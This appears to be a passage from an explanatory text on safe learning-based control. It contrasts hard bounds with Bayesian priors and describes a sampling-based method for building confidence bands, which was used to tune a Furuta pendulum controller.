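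A hard bound acts like a prior that gives no probability to values outside it. If a designer wrongly assumes |a − 1| ≤ 0.05, no amount of data will bring the estimate to 1.1, though the data may eventually contradict the assumption. But the narrow Gaussian prior, which had the same centre and a similar width, recovered to 87% coverage after 1,600 samples. A prior can also express that some values within a bound are much more plausible than others.

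Tokmak and colleagues make the prior explicit by having the designer supply a program that generates plausible functions, including ones with sudden jumps. They adjust each generated function to fit the data, then use the band formed by the highest and lowest values at each point. For one function on a grid of 100 settings, a 90% band with 99% confidence requires about 2,300 generated functions. They used this method to tune the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, and had no safety violations. The guarantee assumes that the true function is another draw from the same program.

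An engineer can sometimes justify a hard bound with a physical fact. A motor's torque, for example, limits how fast a robot arm can accelerate, but no comparable fact determines a kernel's length scale. A certificate based on a correct slope limit must also hold for the most dangerous system that limit allows, whereas a prior may give that system so little weight that its failures hardly affect the posterior probability of safety.
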